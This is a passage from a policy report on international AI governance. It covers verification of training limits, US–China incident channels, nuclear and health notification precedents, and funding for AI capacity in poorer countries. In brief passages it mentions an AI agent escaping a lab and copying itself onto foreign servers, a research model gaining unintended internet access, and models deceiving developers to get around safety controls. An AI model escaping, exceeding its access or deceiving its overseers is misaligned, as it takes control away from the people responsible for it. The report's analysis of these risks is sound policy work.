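2. The developer later sends the real files to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
3. The centre checks the files against the commitments and runs the other government's secret tests on them.
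4. Only the result leaves the building, for example "compliant" or "not compliant".

Nobody has built such a centre. Both governments would also have to trust the equipment that makes the commitments, and nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Simpler devices partly avoid this problem, because the two sides could make them together using older manufacturing methods.

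War on the Rocks warns that progress on one part of the problem can make another part worse. Better AI analysis would help inspectors find violations, but it would also help them infer secrets from the same data, so the inspected state might release fewer records. A neutral centre would reduce this problem as long as the records stayed inside it, but it would not satisfy domestic politicians who treat any remaining doubt as proof of cheating.

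Verification will always leave some doubt. When US Secretary of State George Shultz defended the 1987 missile treaty, he testified that there is "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". Imperfect checks can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. But if one undetected project could be decisive or catastrophic, as MIRI assumes, no penalty afterwards would help.

Governments can also make a less demanding agreement, only to give notice of large training runs. Both sides could continue training, so an undetected violation would do less harm than it would under a ban. War on the Rocks considers such a bargain plausible if neither country expects a small lead to last. A leading country that expected to win outright would have no reason to give notice.

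### What a UN body could do

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines how each of the nuclear agency's methods could apply to AI. A UN inspectorate on that model would have wide legitimacy, but it could enter a data centre only with the host state's consent. If it reported a violation by the United States or China to the Security Council, that country could veto any binding response. The inspectorate would also depend on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have often alerted the IAEA to violations. For AI, the best-informed agencies probably belong to the two countries under inspection.

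Washington and Beijing might prefer to inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. A third option, from *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), is to have a network of national AI safety institutes run the audits. The institutes have more technical expertise than the UN, but their network does not currently include China. Under any of these arrangements, good inspections alone would not keep a state in the agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) gives the example of the United States withdrawing from the nuclear deal with Iran.

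As a neutral host, the UN could provide the site and legal status for a shared data centre. The parties would still need to guard it themselves, because neither would entrust its best models to UN security staff. The UN's main contribution would be to let other states learn the results, which a purely bilateral centre might keep from them. Researchers could start on the technology before governments agree on a host. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Chinese and Western scholars, calls for research on verification methods that both countries can trust.

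Keeping records is the most realistic of the three roles. Governments have voluntarily reported weapons transfers to the UN Register of Conventional Arms since 1992. A similar register for AI could hold declarations of large data centres and chip shipments, along with commitments to more sensitive files that stay with their owners. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has published a brief on verifying frontier AI, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*.

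A voluntary register would not verify anything by itself, and a state could omit chips it wanted to hide. It would still help later inspectors, who would otherwise have to reconstruct years of chip sales from company records. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when an agreement begins. That search would be smaller if fewer chips were untracked by then.

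## Warning other states of AI incidents

An incident notification is a message from one government to other governments, or to an international body, about an AI event that may harm them. It works only if it arrives while the recipients can still protect themselves. Notification needs far less trust than verification because a government can warn others about an AI accident without letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

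Public incident databases are mainly for learning from incidents after they happen. OECD's *UK Navy to Deploy AI-Powered System for Underwater Surveillance* (2025), an entry in a database of news stories about AI, classes an AI system for tracking submarines as a "hazard" because it had harmed nobody but plausibly could. Researchers can look for patterns in such entries, but a database built from news stories misses anything a company has kept secret.

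Domestic reporting rules require companies to inform their own government. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* gives three examples: California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, New York gives them about 72 hours to do so, and China requires rapid reports of serious incidents. A government that receives such a report may still tell no other country.

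International notification depends on these duties, because a government can pass on only what it knows. In Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress, and the White House accord that AI companies signed in September sets no deadline for telling regulators. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs.

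### What a scheme must settle

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets out seven design choices for domestic schemes, including whether reporting is compulsory and whether the person reporting can stay anonymous. A scheme between states has to settle at least six points. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in California and copies itself to rented servers in Singapore:

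1. **What counts as an incident.** Singapore would want to know before the agent did any damage, but a scheme that covered every near miss could bury governments in warnings.
2. **Who reports.** The laboratory would know first, and the American government might know nothing until the laboratory told it.
3. **Who receives the report.** It could go to Singapore alone, to every state, or to a central body that decides whom to tell.
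4. **How fast.** A limit of 72 hours is far too slow for software that can copy itself in minutes, so the first message would have to go out before anyone knew the cause.
5. **What stays confidential.** Singapore would need the addresses of the servers and a way to recognise the copies. It would not need the model's design or the method of escape.
6. **Who helps.** Singapore might need the laboratory's engineers to find and remove every copy.

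### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed a direct line between the two countries more than two years before they agreed to one. On 20 September 2026, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, agreed to a formal dialogue with an "incident line". Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, and named uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

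Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at their summit in Washington later that week. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) noted that neither government had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

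In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a channel for rapid warnings of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's other aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models and keeping human judgment in control. About a week later, the channel was still not working. Sources told Reuters that the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, VOA reported. Bessent praised the understanding on military AI after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, but neither government has since announced that the channel has opened. The two leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne.

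According to Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, China has published no clear agenda for the talks, which has let the United States shape many of the proposed topics. American researchers have supplied detailed designs. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, recommends a voluntary channel run by civilian agencies. It would carry technical facts about accidents, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. The two governments would deal with attacks by states outside this channel. Officials would also use the channel for routine exchanges, so that it would work when an incident occurred.

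Existing hotlines have a poor record. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A separate defence line requires 48 hours' notice. They suggest civilian hosts partly because military contacts are especially vulnerable to political quarrels. But the Beijing–Washington hotline was set up for the two countries' leaders, not their armed forces, so civilian hosts may help less than Elmgren and Koh hope.

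Elmgren also proposes a broader body with Godek in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. This standing dialogue would have military and civilian subgroups, which would agree on definitions, exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents. Godek and Elmgren model it on regular talks about encounters between the two navies. China cancelled a round of those talks in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so the narrower design looks safer, at least for the emergency line.

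### What nuclear accidents and epidemics teach

States already run two nearly universal warning schemes through the UN system. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion. They rewrote the World Health Organization's older International Health Regulations in 2005, after China had been slow to report SARS.

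| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations | US–China channel proposed by Elmgren and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | A release of radiation that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | Certain diseases, and any event that meets two of four tests | An event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Who reports | The state responsible for the site or activity | A national contact office | Either government, voluntarily |
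| To whom | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | The World Health Organization | The other government |
| How fast | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of assessing the event | Urgently, with no fixed deadline |
| What stays confidential | Anything the reporting state gives in confidence | Most early reports, which go to governments first | Intelligence and accusations stay out altogether |
| Who helps | States can request aid under a companion treaty | The World Health Organization offers help | Nobody has a duty to |

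The nuclear convention has had few tests. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no state reported an accident. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. Levels in the rest of Europe were so low that the convention may not have required a warning. Still, other countries knew something had happened because they could measure the ruthenium. An AI model that misbehaves inside a private data centre sends no such signal across the border, so a state can more easily leave the incident unreported.

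The health regulations have a longer record, and reports under them have often been late. Ebola spread in Guinea from December 2013, but the government did not notify the World Health Organization until March 2014, mainly because local clinics had not recognised the disease. The organisation learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019. It asked China for confirmation the next day and got an answer on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours.

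Prompt reporting can also hurt the country that reports. South Africa told the World Health Organization about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that reported an AI escape might likewise see other countries block its companies' products, and a reporting deadline would not remove this incentive to stay silent.

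The health regulations let the World Health Organization act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, so it does not have to wait for a report from the country with the most to lose. The same right would be especially useful for AI, because an international body could follow up a news story or a tip from an engineer. No UN body has this right for AI incidents, and incidents are not among the Global Dialogue's topics.

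### The emergency platform that states did not approve

Notifying governments of a danger does not organise a response to it. In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform to organise such responses, and he described it in more detail in 2023. The platform would have been a set of agreed procedures, not a permanent institution. The Secretary-General would have activated them when a crisis hit several regions and sectors at once, bringing together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies for a limited time. The possible triggers included pandemics and large disruptions in cyberspace, which could cover an AI emergency.

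Several governments feared that the platform would give the Secretary-General too much discretion or duplicate the work of existing bodies. In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, states dropped the platform and instead asked the Secretary-General to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response to "complex global shocks" within "existing authorities" and in consultation with them. The Secretary-General can still call a meeting about an AI emergency, but states have not agreed on a procedure for deciding when an event is serious enough or who must attend.

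### OpenAI's pause in September

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause began on the day Bessent and He agreed on the incident line.

The public learned about it in stages. In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness, and ABC News reported in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the company had scaled back development. Altman briefed the UN Security Council on AI on 23 September, during the pause. That same week, OpenAI called for secure channels for governments worldwide to share information about emerging threats. The company published its fuller account in November, at least a month after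 the pause ended. It is not publicly clear when OpenAI told the American government, or whether anyone formally warned another state.

Even California's law may not have required a report. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The event would have met Elmgren and Koh's definition only if it had needed an urgent, large-scale response.

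A universal scheme modelled on the health regulations might well have covered this incident. The four tests are whether an event is serious, is unusual, could spread abroad, and could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A model that unexpectedly reaches the internet is unusual, and it could in principle spread. A report within 24 hours would have let other developers check their own systems for the same gap several weeks earlier. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet, a precaution that others could have copied without learning any secrets. The main drawback of a report would have been commercial, since rivals would have learned that OpenAI had stopped.

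### The cryptographic weaknesses

The second case began with a discovery, and nothing had yet gone wrong. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The news spread in this order:

1. **The US government.** Both companies reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials on what to disclose and when, according to Anthropic (2026).
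2. **Britain and some companies.** Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports. AI companies also briefed the head of Cloudflare, an internet security firm, according to Gongora, in *Digital security*. Neither report gives a date.
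3. **Everyone else, on 2 December.** The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to upgrade their encryption sooner, and cited private disclosures by AI companies. Eight large technology companies supported the call.
4. **The public again, on 3 and 5 December.** Britain confirmed that the discovery was valid and affected algorithms in use. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their part, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

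Governments outside America's intelligence partnerships probably heard the warning on 2 December, along with the public. It was also confusing, because on 30 November Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on the newer encryption standards that organisations are supposed to adopt. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even experts unsure how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrencies plunged.

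A universal scheme could have sent every government the same short notice through a contact who could answer questions. The notice would have stated that the discovery was genuine, posed no immediate threat, and did not endanger the newer standards. This would have reduced the confusion and might have given less well-connected governments a few extra days or weeks. The proposed US–China channel would probably not have carried the news, because Elmgren and Koh want to keep intelligence matters out of it, and a weakness in encryption is valuable to both countries' spies.

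### Whether a wide warning spreads the danger

If Anthropic and OpenAI had sent their full findings to 193 governments, at least one would probably have tried to use them, and the details could have leaked to criminals. This is a strong argument against sharing methods widely, but a much weaker one against sharing advice, because every organisation can fix these weaknesses by moving to the newer standards, without knowing how the attack works.

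Even a bare warning tells other researchers that there is a weakness to find. Cloudflare's chief executive went further and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of encryption, was affected. That may have been only cautious advice, but it shows how hard it is to control what people say once many have been briefed. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies replied in effect that adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. If so, secrecy only delays those discoveries, and its value depends on how many people upgrade their encryption in the meantime.

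Telling a single government is also risky. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so other states have to trust that it did not exploit the weaknesses before warning them. A rule that let a government withhold technical details, but not the warning, would limit the advantage of knowing first. Security researchers already do something similar when they give a software company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it.

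The objection is strongest when there is no remedy to recommend. If a model found a cheap way to make a dangerous virus, warning every government would protect few people until someone had a vaccine or a means of detection, and it might prompt others to search for the method. In such cases, a scheme should let governments tell only those who can work on a defence.

Delayed warnings about encryption mostly hurt those who are slow to upgrade. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. A health ministry with old computers and few engineers will take much longer, so it has more to gain from an early warning than either company.

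## Sharing access to AI and the capacity to govern it

An early warning about weak encryption does little for a health ministry that has nobody to install the replacement. Poorer states want help with this and much else, and proposals for helping them use four terms that need separating:

- Access to models is the ability to use an AI system, either through a company's service or by downloading the weights.
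- Access to compute is the use of chips, owned or rented, to run, adapt or train models.
- Capacity-building is broader and also covers skills and institutions.
- Benefit-sharing passes on part of the gains from AI, such as money or new medicines, even to people who never use it.

A country can have access to AI without having the chips, earning the revenue or being able to check how well the system works. Suppose a health ministry buys an American chatbot for its rural clinics. The chatbot runs on chips in Virginia, the fees go to a company in California, and nobody at the ministry can check how often it gets a dose wrong in the local language. The supplier can also end the service. If the ministry downloads an open model instead, no supplier can withdraw it and patient records can stay in the country, but the ministry needs chips and engineers to run it.

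Even a good model needs institutions around it. The UN Scientific Panel on AI gives the example of India, where AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved thousands of them from blindness because a care network was already in place to treat them.

### Who has the computing power

In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China had 15%, according to an estimate the Panel cites. All other countries, including rich ones such as Japan and Germany, shared the remaining 10%.

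According to Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission*, 2.2 billion people, a little over a quarter of humanity, are still offline. They need an internet connection before offers of AI models can help them directly.

Poor countries could do a lot with far less compute than frontier developers use. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI* reports an estimate that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour. About 285 chips running day and night would supply that. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 69 million GPU-hours on H100s, nearly 28 times as much. African demand would surely grow once people had the chips, but the comparison suggests that a useful minimum is affordable.

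### The proposed fund and the money donors have committed

Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI to pay for such a minimum. His report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 have unreliable electricity, few experts and usually no national AI strategy, while those in tier 4 build their own large models. The fund would concentrate on tier 0, where private investors expect too little profit. It would give each country enough skills, compute, data and existing models to try out AI in public services, along with help writing a strategy and joining international talks. Guterres thinks an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries up one tier in two to four years.

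Most of the money would come from governments and foundations. The United Nations report also suggests that big technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions. The report cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but governments made that charge compulsory. Another idea is to sell bonds backed by donors' future payments, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does. This makes money available sooner, but it works only if donors first make legally binding pledges.

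In July 2026 Guterres said he would "shortly" send the Assembly his recommendations for the fund. In late November he still described the fund as something he had proposed, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). No donor appears to have pledged money to it.

Donors have been more willing to pay for programmes they control. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced $1 billion for AI in Africa in November 2025, and a year later a little over a tenth of it was being put to use, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The office involved finances UAE exports, partly by lending to governments that buy from UAE companies. South Korea has promised $20 million to an Asian Development Bank fund that will support a centre in South Korea, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea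 pledges $20 mil. to ADB fund for AI projects* (2026).

The Gates Foundation has committed $1 billion over two years, with about $400 million each for health and education and about $100 million each for farming and for data in neglected languages (24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*). The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting a larger plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in five countries (Whitehead 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*).

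The UAE and Gates commitments alone total $2 billion, which is within the range Guterres asked for, so the shortage is mainly of money that donors will let a common body spend. This matters for countries that no donor has a particular reason to choose. According to a calculation in the 2025 United Nations report, 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might get nothing from the international programmes announced so far, even if a planned African fund covered that whole continent.

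### A network of centres and a commission of leaders

The capacity-building network has made more progress, probably because it can start with existing institutions. Representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed its founding framework in Geneva on 5 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). By late November it had 27 centres in five regions. It plans to train people, promote open computing infrastructure and share knowledge. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai helped coordinate the launch, after spending a year training officials and researchers from developing countries in AI ethics, security governance and international cooperation. China will therefore have some influence over what the network's first students learn.

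ITU's AI for Good Global Commission first met the same week. Its co-chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce. The 44 founding members include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland and the chief executives of Qualcomm and Vodafone. *About the Commission* lists its subjects as public trust, access to AI, and the use of AI on global problems. The members meet once a year and issue calls to action, so any result depends on what they do with their own budgets and authority.

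Executives who sell chips and network services know what it costs to build infrastructure, but they would also profit from building more. Over 45 civil society organisations and experts have asked ITU for strong representation of civil society and academia on the commission, according to ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026).

### What the United States and China offer

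China presents its offer as cooperation. At the network's launch, Chinese representative Shen Jian promised support for joint development and shared benefits, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Attends Launch of Global AI Capacity Development Network* (2026). China also leads the World AI Cooperation Organization, but China's open models have probably helped other countries more so far.

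The American offer is mostly commercial. An executive order of July 2025 promotes exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. Third World Network cites a RAND analysis in which American platforms received 93% of visits to major language-model websites in August 2025, and Chinese ones about 6%. These figures omit people who run downloaded models, so they probably understate the use of Chinese AI.

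The New Delhi declaration, which both countries endorsed, calls for AI to be shared equitably (The National, 2026), but it doesn't require either country to hand over any chips or models.

### The case for trading access for restraint

Some people hope for an exchange over AI like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with access to technology in return for restraint. Camelli and de Mooij, for example, put common tests for frontier models and access to compute in the same package. The argument has four premises:

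1. Developing states want AI capacity that they cannot easily build alone.
2. Other states want restraint, such as safety tests or limits on training.
3. Each side controls something the other wants.
4. Each side can stop delivering if the other breaks its promise.

Good evidence supports the first premise, since capacity-building was the governments' top priority in their submissions to the Global Dialogue. They may be right to expect large gains, though forecasts vary widely. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) cites the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy in a decade. In the same article, the World Bank says AI could bring developing countries a century of development in that time if they act quickly on power, connectivity and skills.

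These governments also want a say in the rules. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the Security Council in September that developing countries should not merely receive standards that others had written. Offering these governments chips in exchange for accepting a finished set of rules would probably offend them.

The second premise is complicated by the fact that the states that ask most openly for restraint, such as Finland and Norway, do not build frontier AI. They can pay for capacity, but only the United States and China can restrain most frontier developers. The full bargain therefore needs funders, the two AI powers and recipients, and it works only if the United States and China want something from the recipients.

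Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the form of aid. A donor can cut off cloud services but cannot take back training it has already given. It could pay in instalments, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does by tying grants to agreed targets. Guterres's report suggests this method for AI, with each instalment depending on milestones in a country's own capacity. Donors could add safety milestones, such as a working test laboratory.

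### What recipients could withhold

Developing states can use their votes to deny a set of rules the appearance of global consent. The South Centre (2026), a research body of developing countries, says AI governance is legitimate only if these countries have an equal voice in it. Such legitimacy matters to Guterres and to European governments, but less to Donald Trump, who told the General Assembly in September that warnings about AI were vastly overblown. His government had already lost the vote on the Scientific Panel and had not changed course.

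Some countries can also use access to their customers as leverage. Emmanuel Macron wants companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. India or Brazil could threaten to withhold access, especially together with Europe. The poorest countries could not, because AI companies do so little business there. Guterres's report describes private-sector support for AI in tier 0 countries as "extremely low to non-existent".

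A third possibility is for a country without an AI industry to make a promise about the future. It gives up nothing today by agreeing not to train frontier models, but it could also agree not to host data centres that inspectors cannot visit. This second promise would be valuable under any limit on training, because a developer trying to evade the limit would look for a country outside it. It would become more valuable as the compute needed for a given capability fell and smaller sites became dangerous. The AI powers would therefore have reason to offer something in return for such promises early, if they wanted a limit at all.

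### Whether the AI powers would pay

They could easily afford it, since Guterres put private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars, and even a $3 billion fund would be about 0.6% of that.

The United States and China may be unwilling to offer other countries access to AI in return for accepting safety rules. The American government opposes global governance of AI and does not want a slowdown, so it has little reason to offer other countries anything for their help in arranging one. China does want developing countries' support, but it can win that support with training and open models while accepting no limits on its own developers. Its open models also weaken everyone else's bargaining position, because access offered in return for accepting safety rules is worth less to a country that can download a capable Chinese model for free. A supplier could still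 ask for something in exchange for large amounts of compute or unpublished frontier models.

The full bargain therefore looks unlikely for now. A smaller deal between developing countries and safety-minded middle powers is more promising. The middle powers would pay for skills and shared compute, and the recipients would support common tests, apply the same conditions to companies in their markets and open their data centres to inspection. Developers that broke the conditions would risk losing a larger market and would have fewer places to avoid inspection, though the deal would not stop an American or Chinese training run.

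### Would wider access spread dangerous capabilities?

Criminals can also use AI provided as aid, particularly if it comes as open models, whose safeguards users can remove. The UN Scientific Panel on AI considers poorer countries especially vulnerable to misuse because they have less capacity to limit the damage.

Even modest amounts of compute need some supervision. Africa's estimated 2.5 million GPU-hours, if used for a single training run on H100s, would provide about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the amount that trained DeepSeek-R1. At the Bridgetown summit in November, participants proposed regional pools that would give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A shared pool would normally serve hundreds of users, and its operator could cap the size of each job and record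 who ran it. This would make the pool easier to supervise than the same chips scattered among private buyers.

The objection is much stronger against publishing the weights of the most capable models. A donor can help a tier 0 country without publishing them, because such a country mostly lacks the means to use the models already available.

### Would programmes run with large companies deepen dependence?

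Bradley McNeil argues in Tech Policy Press that a global fund could reinforce the dependence it is meant to reduce. If technology companies contribute computing time, models and training courses, recipients may build their public services around those companies' products. Local ownership does not necessarily help, because a domestic firm's data centre may still run on Nvidia chips, Amazon's cloud software and OpenAI's models.

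Guterres's plan offers some protection. Recipients would sit on the steering committee with donors and UN bodies, independent experts would assess the projects, and all contributions would be public. The fund could also require cash instead of company credits, and systems that let users change suppliers. For chips, though, there is often no good alternative, because Nvidia has at least 80% of the AI chip design market.

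McNeil is right that spreading AI and reducing the power of the companies that make it are different goals. A fund can spread AI while making it harder to reduce that power. But a country that refuses all help from these companies may still end up using their consumer products, and have no staff who can negotiate a contract. Countries could gain more independence by pooling their resources. Chatham House recommends such "compute coalitions" and mentions a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners.

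### Would capacity-building crowd out safety?

Diplomats have limited time, and the first Global Dialogue showed that "more AI for everyone" is easier to agree on than a limit. Companies also have a commercial interest in emphasising access. At Bridgetown, Microsoft's Brad Smith said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it should spread faster, especially in developing countries.

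The danger is real, but leaving out capacity-building would not produce a safety agreement. Governments without technical staff cannot judge a proposed test, and they have little reason to work on rules that offer them nothing. Participants at Bridgetown called for both human control of frontier models and shared chips. It would be more practical for donors to reserve part of every capacity budget for safety work, so that spending on chips could not use up all the money.

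### Aid that serves both aims

| Form of aid | Use to the recipient | Use for safety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation skills and institutes | Choosing systems that work locally | More independent testers | Developers may refuse deeper access |
| Data and tests in local languages | Models that serve more people | Exposes gaps in safeguards | Published gaps may help attackers |
| Security and incident staff | Services that stay online | Warnings reach someone who can act | Trained staff may leave for better pay |
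| Shared compute pools | Local research and adapted models | Some, if operators monitor large jobs | Reliance on foreign chips |
| Free credits for company models | Quick access | Little, though the company can block misuse | The company can withdraw them |

Evaluation skills are probably the best investment of the five. A tester in Nairobi could download an open model and check whether it gives safe medical advice in Swahili, then use the same methods to see whether it helps people commit fraud. The Panel points out that safeguards designed elsewhere may miss an East African scam that uses mobile payment services and local languages. The health ministry would learn which system to buy, and other countries would learn about a weakness the developer had not reported.

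The Panel suggests building national and regional safety institutes and lending technical experts to regulators. These need salaries and modest compute, so donors who would never pay for a frontier data centre could fund them. Some of the work has started with the launch of a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, described in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) wants the existing network of safety institutes to work with the Scientific Panel on what to measure and how. Kenya is the only African member of that network, so adding more testers from developing countries would also give those countries some of the influence over standards that their governments have sought.

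## Why states have not agreed on AI safety

Hardly any government objects to training more people to test AI. Governments disagree about what should happen when a model fails a test, and they have different reasons for disagreeing. Suppose a treaty would ban the release of any frontier model that had not passed an independent test. A government might stay out for one of three reasons:

- Its interests conflict with the treaty, perhaps because its companies lead the field and would lose months of that lead.
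- It believes that the danger is exaggerated.
- It would accept the test if its rivals did, but does not trust them to apply it.

Weak institutions are a fourth obstacle. Even when governments are willing to cooperate, an agreement can fail if no international body has the authority, money or information to run it.

| Obstacle | What it blocks most | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interests | Limits on frontier development, rules for open models, a large common fund | Scientific reports, voluntary standards |
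| Differing beliefs | A slowdown, red lines against loss of control | Bans on dangers that every government recognises, such as biological weapons |
| Distrust | Any limit that needs inspectors, prompt reports of a state's own accidents | Promises that each side would keep anyway |
| Weak institutions | A UN inspectorate, fast warnings to all states, assessment of unreleased models | Agreements that governments carry out themselves |

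Different obstacles to agreement need different remedies. Payments or access to technology can change a government's interests, evidence can change its beliefs, and inspections can reduce distrust. It is often hard to tell which obstacle matters most, because a government that profits from fast development also has a motive to play down the danger.

### The United States

The United States asked for the February 2026 vote on appointing the Scientific Panel and lost it by 117 to 2. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (AP, 2026). She said that the United States, as the world leader in AI, wanted to speed up innovation and would not give authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also objected to the panel's "non-transparent" selection of its members. The American delegation urged the UN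 to focus instead on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026).

America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel, so the American vote did not reflect a general Western dislike of UN work on AI.

Donald Trump and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the position in September. Kratsios told the Security Council that elected representatives would regulate AI for the American people, and that other governments should do the same for theirs, as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports. On 19 November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence), according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist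 regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need careful management.

The belief about risk in those last remarks matters as much as the American lead. The United States also led in AI in March 2024, when it drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. More than 120 other states backed the text, and it passed without a vote, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The United States also voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024. A year later it voted against a similar one, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, and warned of a "global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The commercial stakes had grown in between,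 but the change of president in January 2025 is the more obvious explanation, and another president could change course again.

The American government still accepts some cooperation, but it objects to common rules and to institutions that might one day write them. Kratsios wanted international bodies to share good practices that help countries build their own expertise, and the United States has agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents.

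### China

Chinese officials say they want more international governance of AI. In November 2025 Xi Jinping told the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that a World AI Cooperation Organization could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. China also voted for the Scientific Panel and asked it to treat capacity-building as a core issue. At the Security Council in September 2026, Ambassador Fu Cong accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and said that large technology companies should submit to legal regulation. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* also quotes him complaining about countries "banding together" in an exclusive technology club.

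These positions suit China, which is slightly behind the United States. Wider sharing of technology would weaken the American advantage. Many developing countries also want it, and developing countries have most of the votes at the UN. But China also regulates AI at home, so its calls for rules are probably not just tactical.

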